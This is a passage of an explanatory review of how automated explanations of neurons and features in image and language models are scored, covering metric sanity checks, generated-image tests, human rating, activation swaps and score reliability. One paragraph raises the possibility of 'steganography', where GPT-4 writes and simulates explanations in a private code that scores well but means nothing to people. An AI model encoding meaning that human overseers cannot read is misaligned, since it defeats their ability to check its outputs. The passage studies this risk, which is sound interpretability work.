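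Correlation did best overall, detecting the damage for at least 97 percent of units in each of the eight sets. F1 and IoU passed on average, but when labels were missing, their scores fell for only 57 percent of the output units in a scene classifier. Cosine similarity is almost the same as correlation but depends on a unit's average activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in the bird classifier, cosine similarity became nearly useless for finding the right concepts, while the other metrics did not change.

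Correlation does well only when researchers compute it over all inputs or a fair sample. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried top-and-random scoring, which Bills and colleagues had used, with 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent and 25 random ones. Correlation then failed the extra labels test, for the same reason that a small random sample couldn't expose the broad explanation of the "stop" feature. In the accordion example, a sample of the ten top images and ten random ones will miss all ten mislabelled images about 90 percent of the time, and the correlation will then stay at 1. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for GPT-4 explanations with very high simulation scores.

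Researchers can correct for the oversampling by giving the random inputs more weight. This removes the bias on average, but it doesn't help when the sample contains no mislabelled inputs.

A metric can also give steady results and still be a poor measure of whether an explanation is right. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) simulated how quickly several metrics approach their true values as the number of inputs grows. Plain accuracy converged fastest for both common and rare concepts, even though it had failed both sanity checks. It is steady because the unit is inactive and the concept is absent on most inputs, and those inputs dominate the result whatever the explanation is.

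### How realistic the damage is

When real explanations are too broad or too narrow, the errors involve related concepts rather than random ones. Calling an accordion unit "musical instruments" wrongly includes pianos but not bridges. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. In one version, they replaced each class with the smallest category that contains it. In the other, they replaced a broad category with its largest subclass. Correlation still fell for more than 99 percent of units in both versions. Top-and-random correlation fell for 70 percent of units with the broader categories, compared with 47 percent for random extra labels.

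The sanity checks do not test for a mistake that explainers often make. The missing labels test deletes labels at random, from strong and weak activations alike, but an explainer that sees only top-activating examples will mostly miss the weak ones. Correlation gives weak activations little weight, so it can pass the test and still give an incomplete explanation a higher score than a complete one when a neuron's triggers differ in strength, as in the earlier six-token example. Oikarinen and colleagues present the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

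### Ranking the true concept against its rivals

In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues scored every unit against every concept in a list and ranked all the pairs by score. A classifier with 1,000 classes gives about a million pairs, of which only about a thousand are correct. They summarised the ranking by its average precision, which is 1 if every correct pair comes before every wrong one and close to 0 if the order is random. This is stricter than checking whether each unit's own label gets that unit's highest score, because the scores must also be comparable between units. Researchers rely on this comparability whenever they apply one cut-off, such as 0.8, to all the neurons in a model.

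The table shows four of the ten sets of units and concepts, and the average over all ten. For the third column, Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, both as units and as candidate explanations. For the fourth, the labels came from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase fits an image.

| Metric | ImageNet classes | With broader categories | The same, with SigLIP labels | GPT-2 XL tokens | Average of all ten |
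|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| F1 or IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| AUC, explanation predicts activation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top and random | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

All of these metrics look excellent when the list contains only the original classes, but their results differ once it includes broader categories. Recall falls to 0.08 because every picture of a class also belongs to the categories above it, so those categories tie with the correct answer. Recall's near-perfect result on GPT-2 XL is weak evidence in its favor because no token is a broader version of another, so that test could not expose this problem. A test on known concepts is informative only if some of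 the wrong answers are nearly right, as was also true of the neuron puzzles.

A poor result may also mean that a unit never learned its concept properly. Oikarinen and colleagues trained 112 linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect features of birds from the activations of CLIP. Correlation ranked first among the metrics on these probes but reached only 0.47, compared with 0.89 on the bird classifier's own concept units. The probes got about 90 percent of their labels right, while the concept units got about 97 percent right.

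### CoSy: scoring with generated images

The experiments so far need a labelled dataset. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, wanted to score any explanation of a neuron in an image model, including phrases that no dataset has labels for. Their method has three steps:

1. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes 50 pictures from the explanation, usually with the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the explanation.
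2. The image model processes these pictures and a control set of natural images, while a program records the neuron's activations.
3. The program compares the two sets of activations.

The first comparison is the AUC, the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more than the control image does. The second is the mean activation difference (MAD), the difference between the two mean activations divided by the standard deviation for the control images. MAD is nearly the same as SASC's score.

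Kopf and colleagues checked the method on 50 output units from each of four ImageNet classifiers. The true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen class names between 0.44 and 0.49. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for true names and close to zero for random ones. The results changed little when they removed pictures of the true class from the control set, or when they changed the image generator's random seed, which they tested on six classes with ten seeds each. Generated pictures activated the units slightly more than natural pictures of the same class, but the two ranges mostly overlapped.

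For one classifier, ResNet18, the AUC had a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, a few true names must have scored far below the average. An ambiguous name could cause this. ImageNet has one class called "crane" for the bird and another for the machine, so the generator may draw the wrong one.

The comparison with random names is also an easy test. A random class is seldom close to the right one, so the comparison can't show whether CoSy separates a correct explanation from a slightly wrong one. Like other scores that use generated inputs, CoSy has trouble with explanations that are too narrow. Its AUC treats the activation as a predictor of the concept. In the missing labels test, this version of AUC fell for only 53 percent of units, and a version of MAD fell for 60 percent.

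This weakness is hard to avoid with generated inputs. Some of the control images probably show the concept too, but the method counts them all as negatives, so the concept vector is already missing labels. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a metric that ignores missing labels is useful here because it won't penalise a good explanation for them, but it also can't penalise a narrow explanation. They recommend measuring recall separately on natural inputs, as Huang and colleagues did for text.

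Kopf and colleagues then compared explanation methods on hidden neurons, which have no labels. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average AUC was 0.44 for MILAN, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.96 for INVERT. INVERT chooses the label with the highest AUC from a set of dataset labels, so Kopf and colleagues warn that the comparison may favour it. MILAN's explanations included "white areas" and "nothing", which are hard for an image generator to draw. Its low scores could therefore come from bad explanations, bad pictures or both. The check on output units can't show which, because every class name there refers to something that can be photographed.

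*LINE* (2026) introduces a newer method for explaining neurons in vision models and still uses CoSy as a benchmark. The method also generates images while searching for an explanation, so CoSy may favour it, much as AUC favours INVERT.

### When no single text is correct

Some researchers score an explanation by its similarity to a reference text instead of using activations. For MILAN, online workers wrote the reference texts by describing the images that most activated each neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this method assumes every neuron has one correct description and that somebody can find it. They doubt this for many real neurons, because some are polysemantic and others respond to visual patterns hard to put into words. For such neurons, they would rather measure how well an explanation matches the activations.

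In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) describe neuron 136 in a late layer of ResNet-50, which activates most strongly on snow and skiing and less strongly on dog-like animals. Workers who saw only the top images would describe snow, so an explainer that correctly mentioned dogs would get a lower score for similarity to the workers' description. The lower activations aren't negligible. Across the network, the 100 images with the highest activations, out of 50,000, accounted for only about 1.5 percent of a neuron's total effect on the classifier's predictions and loss.

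The objection does not apply to a unit that someone built or trained to fit a description. Comparing texts is legitimate for such a unit, although somebody must still judge how close two phrases are. The ranking experiment avoids that judgment by using the true label as one of the candidates.

Ordinary hidden neurons provide a weaker test of the scores, because people's labels for them are only opinions. Statistical guarantees don't help much. Yan and colleagues prove that repeated sampling can produce a set of concepts that contains the right one with a known probability. The proof assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and that its true score is higher than any other by some margin, but nobody knows whether these assumptions hold for a hidden neuron.

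Researchers therefore must choose a metric using labelled units, then trust it on other neurons. The mathematical part of the sanity checks carries over best, because a metric that fails to detect extra labels on a perfect unit is unlikely to do better on a messy one. The rankings carry over less well. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output units may differ systematically from hidden ones.

Even the best metric doesn't determine what a good explanation of a polysemantic neuron should look like. Suppose a neuron has four equally common and equally strong triggers. An explanation that names only one has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. A vague explanation that covers all four, plus three times as many inputs that don't activate the neuron, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1. If the triggers are rare, the correlation is about √0.25 = 0.5 in both cases. Someone who wants to steer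 the model might prefer the first explanation, while an auditor looking for everything the neuron does might prefer the second.

### From exact labels to a simulator

The tests with exact labels gave correlation the best possible concept vector, but a simulation score uses a model's guesses. The SigLIP column above gives some idea of the effect of guessed labels. With broader categories among the candidates, correlation's result fell from 0.94 to 0.70 when SigLIP supplied the labels. The units, images and candidate explanations were the same, so SigLIP's errors caused the drop. The worse labels also made recall, a bad metric, look better. Its result rose from 0.08 to 0.58, probably because SigLIP often failed to assign the broader categories to a picture and so broke the ties.

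Oikarinen and Weng had already used SigLIP as a simulator for image models. They correlated its estimate that a concept is present with the neuron's activation on 10,000 test images. Some correct category names, such as "leporid" (an animal in the rabbit family), scored badly because a simulator can hardly interpret them. A wrong explanation can also score well if the same model writes and simulates it, because the model may misinterpret a phrase in the same way both times. Oikarinen and Weng therefore argue for using two different models, unlike OpenAI's original method.

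On hidden neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, explanations from three earlier methods had average correlations between 0.09 and 0.19. Oikarinen and Weng instead explained each neuron with a weighted combination of several concepts, and the average rose to 0.38. The improvement suggests that much of the problem was describing each neuron with one phrase. SigLIP's errors must account for some of the remaining gap, but no labels exist for measuring how much.

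A language-model simulator has a harder task than SigLIP, because it predicts a value for every token and the right value often depends on the surrounding words. The GPT-2 experiments do not measure how well a simulator does this, because they used a program that could read the right token straight from the text. The sampling problem also appeared in these language experiments. With exact labels, top-and-random scoring lowered the ranking result from 0.99 to 0.67 for GPT-2 small and from 1.00 to 0.77 for GPT-2 XL.

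A direct test would need language-model units with known concepts broader than a single token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes candidates called concept heads, each with a human-assigned label and a one-sentence description. Another language model checks whether a head has learned its concept by comparing the label and description with the tokens that the head favours most, and rates the match from 1 to 5. Because the rating covers only those top tokens, a head could get a 5 and still respond more weakly to something unrelated. Researchers would have to rule that out before using the labels to test a simulator.

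## Checks on real neurons by human raters and by intervention

Nobody assigned concepts to the neurons in GPT-2 XL or Llama, so researchers have to check explanations of them against weaker evidence than a known answer. They mostly ask people which inputs fit an explanation, or change a neuron's activation and see what happens to the model's output.

### OpenAI's validation in 2023

Bills and colleagues used both human raters and intervention when they introduced the simulation score. Their ablation score replaces real activations in GPT-2 XL with simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions change. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues found the simulation score a reasonable proxy for this test, which takes more compute.

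The correlation and ablation scores could easily have disagreed. Suppose a neuron's activations on ten tokens are 8, 3 and eight zeros. The model is already certain of the next token at the 8 but undecided at the 3. A simulator that predicts the 8 but misses the 3 gets a correlation of 0.93. Its ablation score would probably be negative, because it supplies 0 at the only token where the activation matters to the model's output, and the neuron's mean of 1.1 would have been closer to the true value of 3.

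OpenAI's finding suggests that such cases are not typical in GPT-2 XL, but a proxy that works on average can still be wrong about a particular neuron. Both scores also use the same simulated activations. If an explanation is too broad and the test texts contain no hard negatives, the simulation will be accurate and both scores will be high.

The human check addressed another worry, that an explanation might help the simulator without meaning much to a person. Atkinson and Feucht call this steganography. GPT-4 wrote the explanations and also simulated from them, so it could in principle have read "transitional contexts" as "commas after the name of a month" every time. The explanation would then score high without telling a reader what the neuron does. OpenAI had contractors evaluate explanations, and the contractors preferred those with higher scores.

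This makes it unlikely that high scores generally come from a private code. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are correct, since a preference only shows which explanation looks better. In 2023, GPT-4's explanations were still worse than human ones, according to Bills and colleagues, and simulators had not reached human performance, according to Atkinson and Feucht. Some low scores may therefore have come from a simulator that failed to apply a good explanation.

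### Testing what an explanation literally says

Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's explanations without a simulator, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated each explanation as a name for a set of strings. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", and also "the year before 2002". The full set is infinite, so they used a finite part of it. An explanation passes the test perfectly if the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no others.

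They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which make up the top 0.6 percent, and built two groups of test sentences for each:

- To find out whether the neuron fires whenever it should, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one into a sentence.
- To find out whether it fires only when it should, they searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron. GPT-3.5 then judged whether each string fitted the explanation.

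Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because its input is split into tokens rather than letters. They therefore used a program for explanations that involved spelling. They also removed ambiguous sentences.

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. The neurons didn't activate on about a third of the strings that fitted their explanations, and half of the strings that activated them didn't fit. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons, so the explanations contained information about their neurons.

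Many of the errors are obvious. One neuron that was supposed to fire on days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another that was supposed to fire on four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003", and it also fired in a sentence about revamping a website.

These 300 neurons all had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1. Among them, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a higher score within this range did not indicate a more accurate explanation. The score could still be useful across the whole model, because a correlation over such a narrow range can be close to zero even if neurons with a score of 0.9 have much better explanations than neurons with a score of 0.2.

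The cut-off at zero is arguably too strict for recall. A barely positive activation counts as much as a strong one, so an explanation that covers only the strong activations scores lower. OpenAI had claimed only that explanations with a score of at least 0.8 account for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. But zero is the most generous cut-off for precision, since any positive activation counts as a success. A higher cut-off could only lower the precision figure.

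Vague wording is another possible excuse for a low score. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Others name a category and then narrow it, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Suppose the neuron with this last explanation fires on every period and nothing else, and the test strings are half periods and half question marks and exclamation marks. The explanation's precision is 0.5 if the tester counts all the strings as matching it, but 1 if the tester takes "specifically periods" to exclude the other marks.

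Huang and colleagues see this vagueness as a drawback of natural language, and suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better for explanations. But vagueness probably doesn't account for most of the errors they counted, because they had already removed the ambiguous sentences. For example, the explanation "days of the week" clearly covers the string "Thursday".

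They also tested groups of neurons, in case a concept is spread over several. For each explanation, they took the neurons in the same layer with the most similar explanations and trained a probe, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, to detect the concept. With 16 neurons, F1 rose to 0.73. But a probe on 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69, so most of the improvement came from using more neurons and a trained probe rather than from the explanations.

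### Asking people about more than the top images

Huang and colleagues could easily generate strings and check many of them by hand or with a program. For image models, a person has to look at the pictures. Most crowdsourced studies show workers only the images that activate a neuron most, so they measure only recall and can't catch a description that is too broad.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, wanted to measure the correlation over all inputs instead. Workers say whether a concept is present in each image, and a program correlates their answers with the neuron's activations. This is expensive, because three ratings for each of 50,000 images, at 0.4 cents each, cost $600 for one explanation of one neuron.

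A small random sample would be cheaper, but 84 percent of samples of 180 images would completely miss a concept that appears in one image in a thousand. Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often. The chance of picking an image $x$ is roughly proportional to

$$|\,\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)\,|$$

where $\bar a$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar c$ is SigLIP's estimate that the concept is present, both measured in standard deviations from their means. Images where both are high are the likeliest to be picked. To keep this from biasing the result, each rating gets a weight. An image that was ten times as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much.

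This cut the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 30, but the saving depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*, the 2026 version of the same study, reports the average error of the estimated correlation for samples of 180 images. Importance sampling reduced this error from 68 to 9 percent for the half of the neurons whose concepts SigLIP detects almost perfectly. For concepts that SigLIP detects little better than chance, the error was 27 percent with or without importance sampling. Importance sampling therefore helps least with the concepts for which human raters are most needed. Without a model like SigLIP, researchers can choose images by activation alone, which saves less money but still a lot.

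Workers gave the wrong answer about 13 percent of the time, which produces many false positives when a concept is rare. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 images show the concept. A single worker who rated all of them would correctly mark about 43 images and wrongly mark about 6,500. A majority vote among three workers would still produce about 2,300 false positives.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the ratings using Bayes' rule. If $\beta$ is the probability that the concept is present before anyone looks, $\eta$ is the error rate, and $y$ workers say yes while $n$ say no, the odds that it is present are

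$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{y-n}$$

With $\beta$ = 0.05 and $\eta$ = 0.13, two yes votes and one no vote give a probability of only 0.26, while three yes votes give 0.94. A majority vote would treat both cases as a definite yes. The Bayesian method needed about a fifth as many ratings to reach the same accuracy.

They also tried replacing the fixed 0.05 with SigLIP's estimate for each image, which can change the result a great deal. If that estimate is 0.001, the lowest value allowed in the 2025 version, the combined probability is only 0.23 even when all three workers say yes.

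### How the explanation methods ranked

The main study covered 100 random neurons in a late layer of each of two image models, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. Three workers rated each of 180 images, at a cost of about $2.20 per explanation. The table gives the average correlation for five methods, first with the fixed prior and then with SigLIP's estimates.

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ViT, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
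|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| MAIA | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Oikarinen and Weng's method, Linear Explanations, ranks first in every column, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is statistically significant only with the SigLIP prior. With the fixed prior, the p-values are 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for the transformer.

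The SigLIP columns are not a neutral test, because this version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its concepts. If SigLIP wrongly detects a concept in some images, the same mistake can affect both the explanation and the labels used to grade it. Linear Explanations still ranked first when SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2, replaced it as the prior, but the two models may well share mistakes.

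Another test in the supplement avoids this problem. For each class in a new dataset, the researchers found the neuron whose explanation was closest to the class name and used it as a classifier for that class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the neurons found through Linear Explanations had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.75 for INVERT and 0.70 for Describe-and-Dissect. On Places365, a set of scenes, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect were nearly tied. Together, the results are good evidence that Linear Explanations beats the other methods, but only weak evidence that it beats CLIP-Dissect.

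MAIA's descriptions had matched those of human researchers on synthetic neurons, but it came last on ResNet-50 with either prior, so success on the synthetic neurons was a poor guide to this ranking. The raters may be part of the reason. They spent about 15 seconds on each task of 15 images, or roughly a second per image. According to the supplement, such raters may favour simple descriptions over complex ones, and methods based on language models might do better on SAE features, whose top inputs are more representative of the rest.

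The low correlations are harder to interpret than the ranking. A single phrase can't correlate highly with a neuron that has several triggers, and rating errors lower the correlations further. Before the main study, the researchers tested their procedure on five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards, for which ImageNet's labels gave the correct correlation. With three raters and 180 images, the estimates were typically off by 20 to 25 percent.

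In that test, human ratings also added little at this budget. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation without a model's help, and the main study collected only 540. Combining SigLIP with human ratings worked better than using either alone. But SigLIP probably recognises lizards more reliably than it recognises whatever a typical hidden neuron responds to, so human ratings may add more for hidden neurons.

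Human-written labels can cover more than one trigger. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf and colleagues had annotators attach several concepts to a single neuron. Unlike a single reference description, such labels can show that an explainer found one trigger and missed the others. They will still lack any trigger that never appeared in the texts the annotators saw.

### Swapping activations between inputs

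A neuron may respond to years without the model using it to work with years. To find out whether the model does, Huang and colleagues copied activations from one input to another. They first ran GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2000 is" and recorded a neuron's activation. They then ran it on "The year after 2023 is" with that recorded activation in place of the real one. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now continue with 2001 instead of 2024. In symbols, the prediction is

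$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the input that supplies the activation $z$, and $b$ is the input that receives it. $M_{a \leftarrow z}$ is the model with neuron $a$ set to $z$, and $\tau$ extracts the answer from the model's output. The measure is the share of input pairs for which this holds.

The experiment covered explanations of about 80,000 neurons said to respond to numbers, verbs, times or places. Huang and colleagues tested each concept with tasks that GPT-2 XL could already solve, such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb or naming the capital of Canada. For each task, they ranked neurons by how well OpenAI's explanations matched the concept, then swapped the top 1 percent, the top 6 percent and so on up to all of them. They compared this ranking with choosing neurons at random and with choosing those that fired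 most selectively on the relevant words in the test inputs.

Using explanations to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random in every task except numbers. For numbers, the explanations did better than chance but still far worse than selecting by activation.

The comparison with selective neurons shows that some neurons did affect the answers but the explanations failed to find them. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that fired most selectively accounted for 80 percent of the effect. Choosing neurons by selectivity had an advantage, though, because it used the test inputs themselves, while OpenAI's explanations came from general text.

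Twenty percent of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 1,280 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. In the middle and later layers, they had to swap neurons in several consecutive layers at once to change it. They conclude that single neurons are probably the wrong unit for studying causes. If a thousand neurons each carry a small part of the information about a year, swapping one will not change the answer, even if the explanation of that neuron describes its inputs perfectly.

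The swap can also miss a neuron that has an effect. For example, a neuron might output 5 on every year and 0 on everything else, and help the model expect a number next. Its activation is 5 for both 2000 and 2023, so copying it from one sentence to the other changes nothing. The experiment would reveal an effect only if one of the inputs contained something other than a year, such as "college", which Huang and colleagues did allow in their tests. A failed swap between two years shows that the neuron doesn't determine *which* year the model uses, but this doesn't contradict an explanation like "years".

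OpenAI had claimed only to explain which text activates a neuron, not to explain causes. The swaps are therefore better evidence of how useful the explanations are than of whether they are true.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, partly answer the objection about spread-out effects. They too found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so effects spread over many neurons may still be readable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that replacing a neuron's activations with ones simulated from descriptions undid 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

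### Explaining what a neuron does to the output

Instead of testing whether an input description predicts a neuron's effects, researchers can describe the effects directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain why this is possible. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, $w$, to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation $a$. At the end of the model, each possible next token $t$ has its own list of numbers, $u_t$. Ignoring the layers in between and the final rescaling, the neuron changes that token's score by

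$$a\,(u_t \cdot w)$$

The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest values of $u_t \cdot w$ when its activation is positive and those with the lowest values when its activation is negative.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, used the tokens a unit promotes to write descriptions of it, and tested them by intervening on the model. These descriptions captured a unit's effect on the output better than descriptions based on texts that activate the unit did, and combining both kinds worked best.

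A description of its inputs didn't settle what OpenAI's neuron for full stops does, but reading $w$ directly can help. If the neuron signals that a capital letter should come next, $w$ should promote tokens that begin with one. If it adds to a count of sentences, $w$ probably won't promote any obvious group of tokens, because later layers have to process the count before it affects the output. Reading $w$ therefore works best for neurons that directly affect the prediction of the next token, and tells us little about those that pass information to later layers.

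Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" when the model has to name either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The method of Choi and colleagues produced an automated description of when this neuron activates, but the description does not mention John.

An explainer that looked only at the inputs could easily miss the connection between a passage about cracking passwords and a passage about the Gospels. The neuron would appear to have two unrelated triggers, but it contributes the same name to the answer that each passage requires.

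The sign of the activation makes this neuron even harder to interpret. In Llama models, an activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. When the gate is close to zero, the neuron adds almost nothing. This neuron's activations are always negative when the gate is open, so it adds a positive multiple of $-w$, which promotes "John" among other tokens. To use invented numbers, if the gate is 3 and the other number is −2, the activation is −6. If $u_t \cdot w$ is −0.5 for "John", the neuron raises that token's score by 3. Someone who listed the tokens promoted by $+w$ would therefore get the tokens this neuron suppresses.

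The example shows that a simulation score can't detect that the description leaves out "John". The simulator only has to predict when the neuron activates, so it would get a perfect score for doing that without any information about the name. The example doesn't prove the description wrong, because the description could be perfectly accurate about the inputs and still omit "John". One neuron also doesn't show how often such omissions happen.

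## How far scores change with the corpus, the sample and the explainer

Researchers usually score an explanation once, on one sample of text. If another sample would give a very different score, we learn little about the explanation from the first.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A kitchen scale that always reads 100 grams too high is reliable but not valid. Similarly, without hard negatives, a test of the negated "stop" puzzle could give the wrong explanation a perfect score every time. A score may also stay the same across versions of a test because they all contain the same giveaway cues. Chen notes that studies that vary the settings do not measure these cues.

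An unreliable score, on the other hand, can't be a valid measure of individual neurons. Let reliability be the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between neurons. If the rest is noise unrelated to quality, then

$$|\text{correlation between score and quality}| \le \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

For example, a score with a reliability of 0.16 can't correlate above 0.4 with the quality of the explanations, however well designed it is.

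### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues measured reliability on SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. By default, Gemini Flash wrote each explanation from the ten texts that most activated the feature, each 32 tokens long, and also did the scoring. They computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores, and changed one part of the pipeline in each experiment:

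- **Corpus:** They took the texts from the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAEs had been trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Draw:** They made five random selections of ten texts from each feature's top 100 in the Pile.
- **Explainer:** They replaced Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini and gave it the same texts.
- **Wording:** They had Gemini Flash paraphrase each explanation three times and scored all the versions on the same texts.

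A new corpus or draw changes both the explanation and the texts used to test it. A paraphrase changes only the wording.

### The intraclass correlation

Van der Ben and colleagues summarised each experiment with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates reliability as defined above:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's scores across repeated runs. By convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good.

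To estimate it from $k$ runs, let $B$ be $k$ times the variance of the features' average scores, and let $W$ be the average variance of a feature's scores around its own mean. The simplest estimate is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{B - W}{B + (k-1)W}$$

The table applies this to three invented features, with three possible results for the second run.

| | First run | Second run, similar | Second run, reshuffled | Second run, all 0.4 lower |
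|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Feature 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ICC with the first run | | 0.96 | −0.65 | 0.38 |

For the similar run, $B$ is 0.155 and $W$ is 0.0033, so the ICC is 0.152/0.158, or 0.96. The reshuffled run has the same average as the first, 0.5, but the features rank in a different order. Its ICC is negative because the scores vary more within features than between them. True reliability can't be negative, so a negative ICC is a poor estimate of it.

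In the last column, the ICC is only 0.38 even though the features keep the same order and spacing. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) shows that this formula is misleading when whole runs shift up or down. A "consistency" version of the ICC ignores such shifts and would be 1 here.

### What changed the scores

The table gives the ICC for each experiment, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

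| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation scores barely changed when only the explanation's wording changed. They changed moderately with the explainer and almost completely with the sample or the corpus. So a simulator responds to an explanation's meaning, as long as the test texts stay the same. The model that wrote the paraphrases also scored them, which could have made the scores look more stable than they were. But when GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for simulation was still 0.80.

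Detection was the steadiest score overall, and individual features' detection scores changed little between draws. One feature of Pythia-160M had a detection score of 0.65 in all five draws, while its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. However, detection's ICC across draws was low too, and different features' detection scores were close together, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With ten activating texts and ten others, changing one yes-or-no answer moves the score by 0.05, which could be enough to change a feature's place in the ranking.

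Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even when only the wording changed. Its scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57 in nearly every condition, and guessing would give 0.5. If the scorer mostly guesses, a second run can reproduce few of the differences between scores. This is strong evidence against this version of fuzzing, but a version on which the scorer did better might also be more reliable.

Checking whether the explanations changed does not reveal unstable scores. On Pythia-160M, explanations from different draws had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, higher than the 0.85 for explanations from different explainers, but the simulation scores were far less stable across draws.

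### A closer look at the random draws

Feature 2208 had a detection score of 0.65 in every draw. The explainer described it in nearly the same words each time, as algebraic equations and variable assignments. The table compares the feature's simulation scores with the averages over all the features tested.

| | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2208 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.50 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
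| Average, Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Average, Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the test texts caused the changes, since the explanation hardly changed. But in four of the five draws, the feature's score was within 0.1 of the average for Pythia-160M, so most of the change was not specific to this feature.

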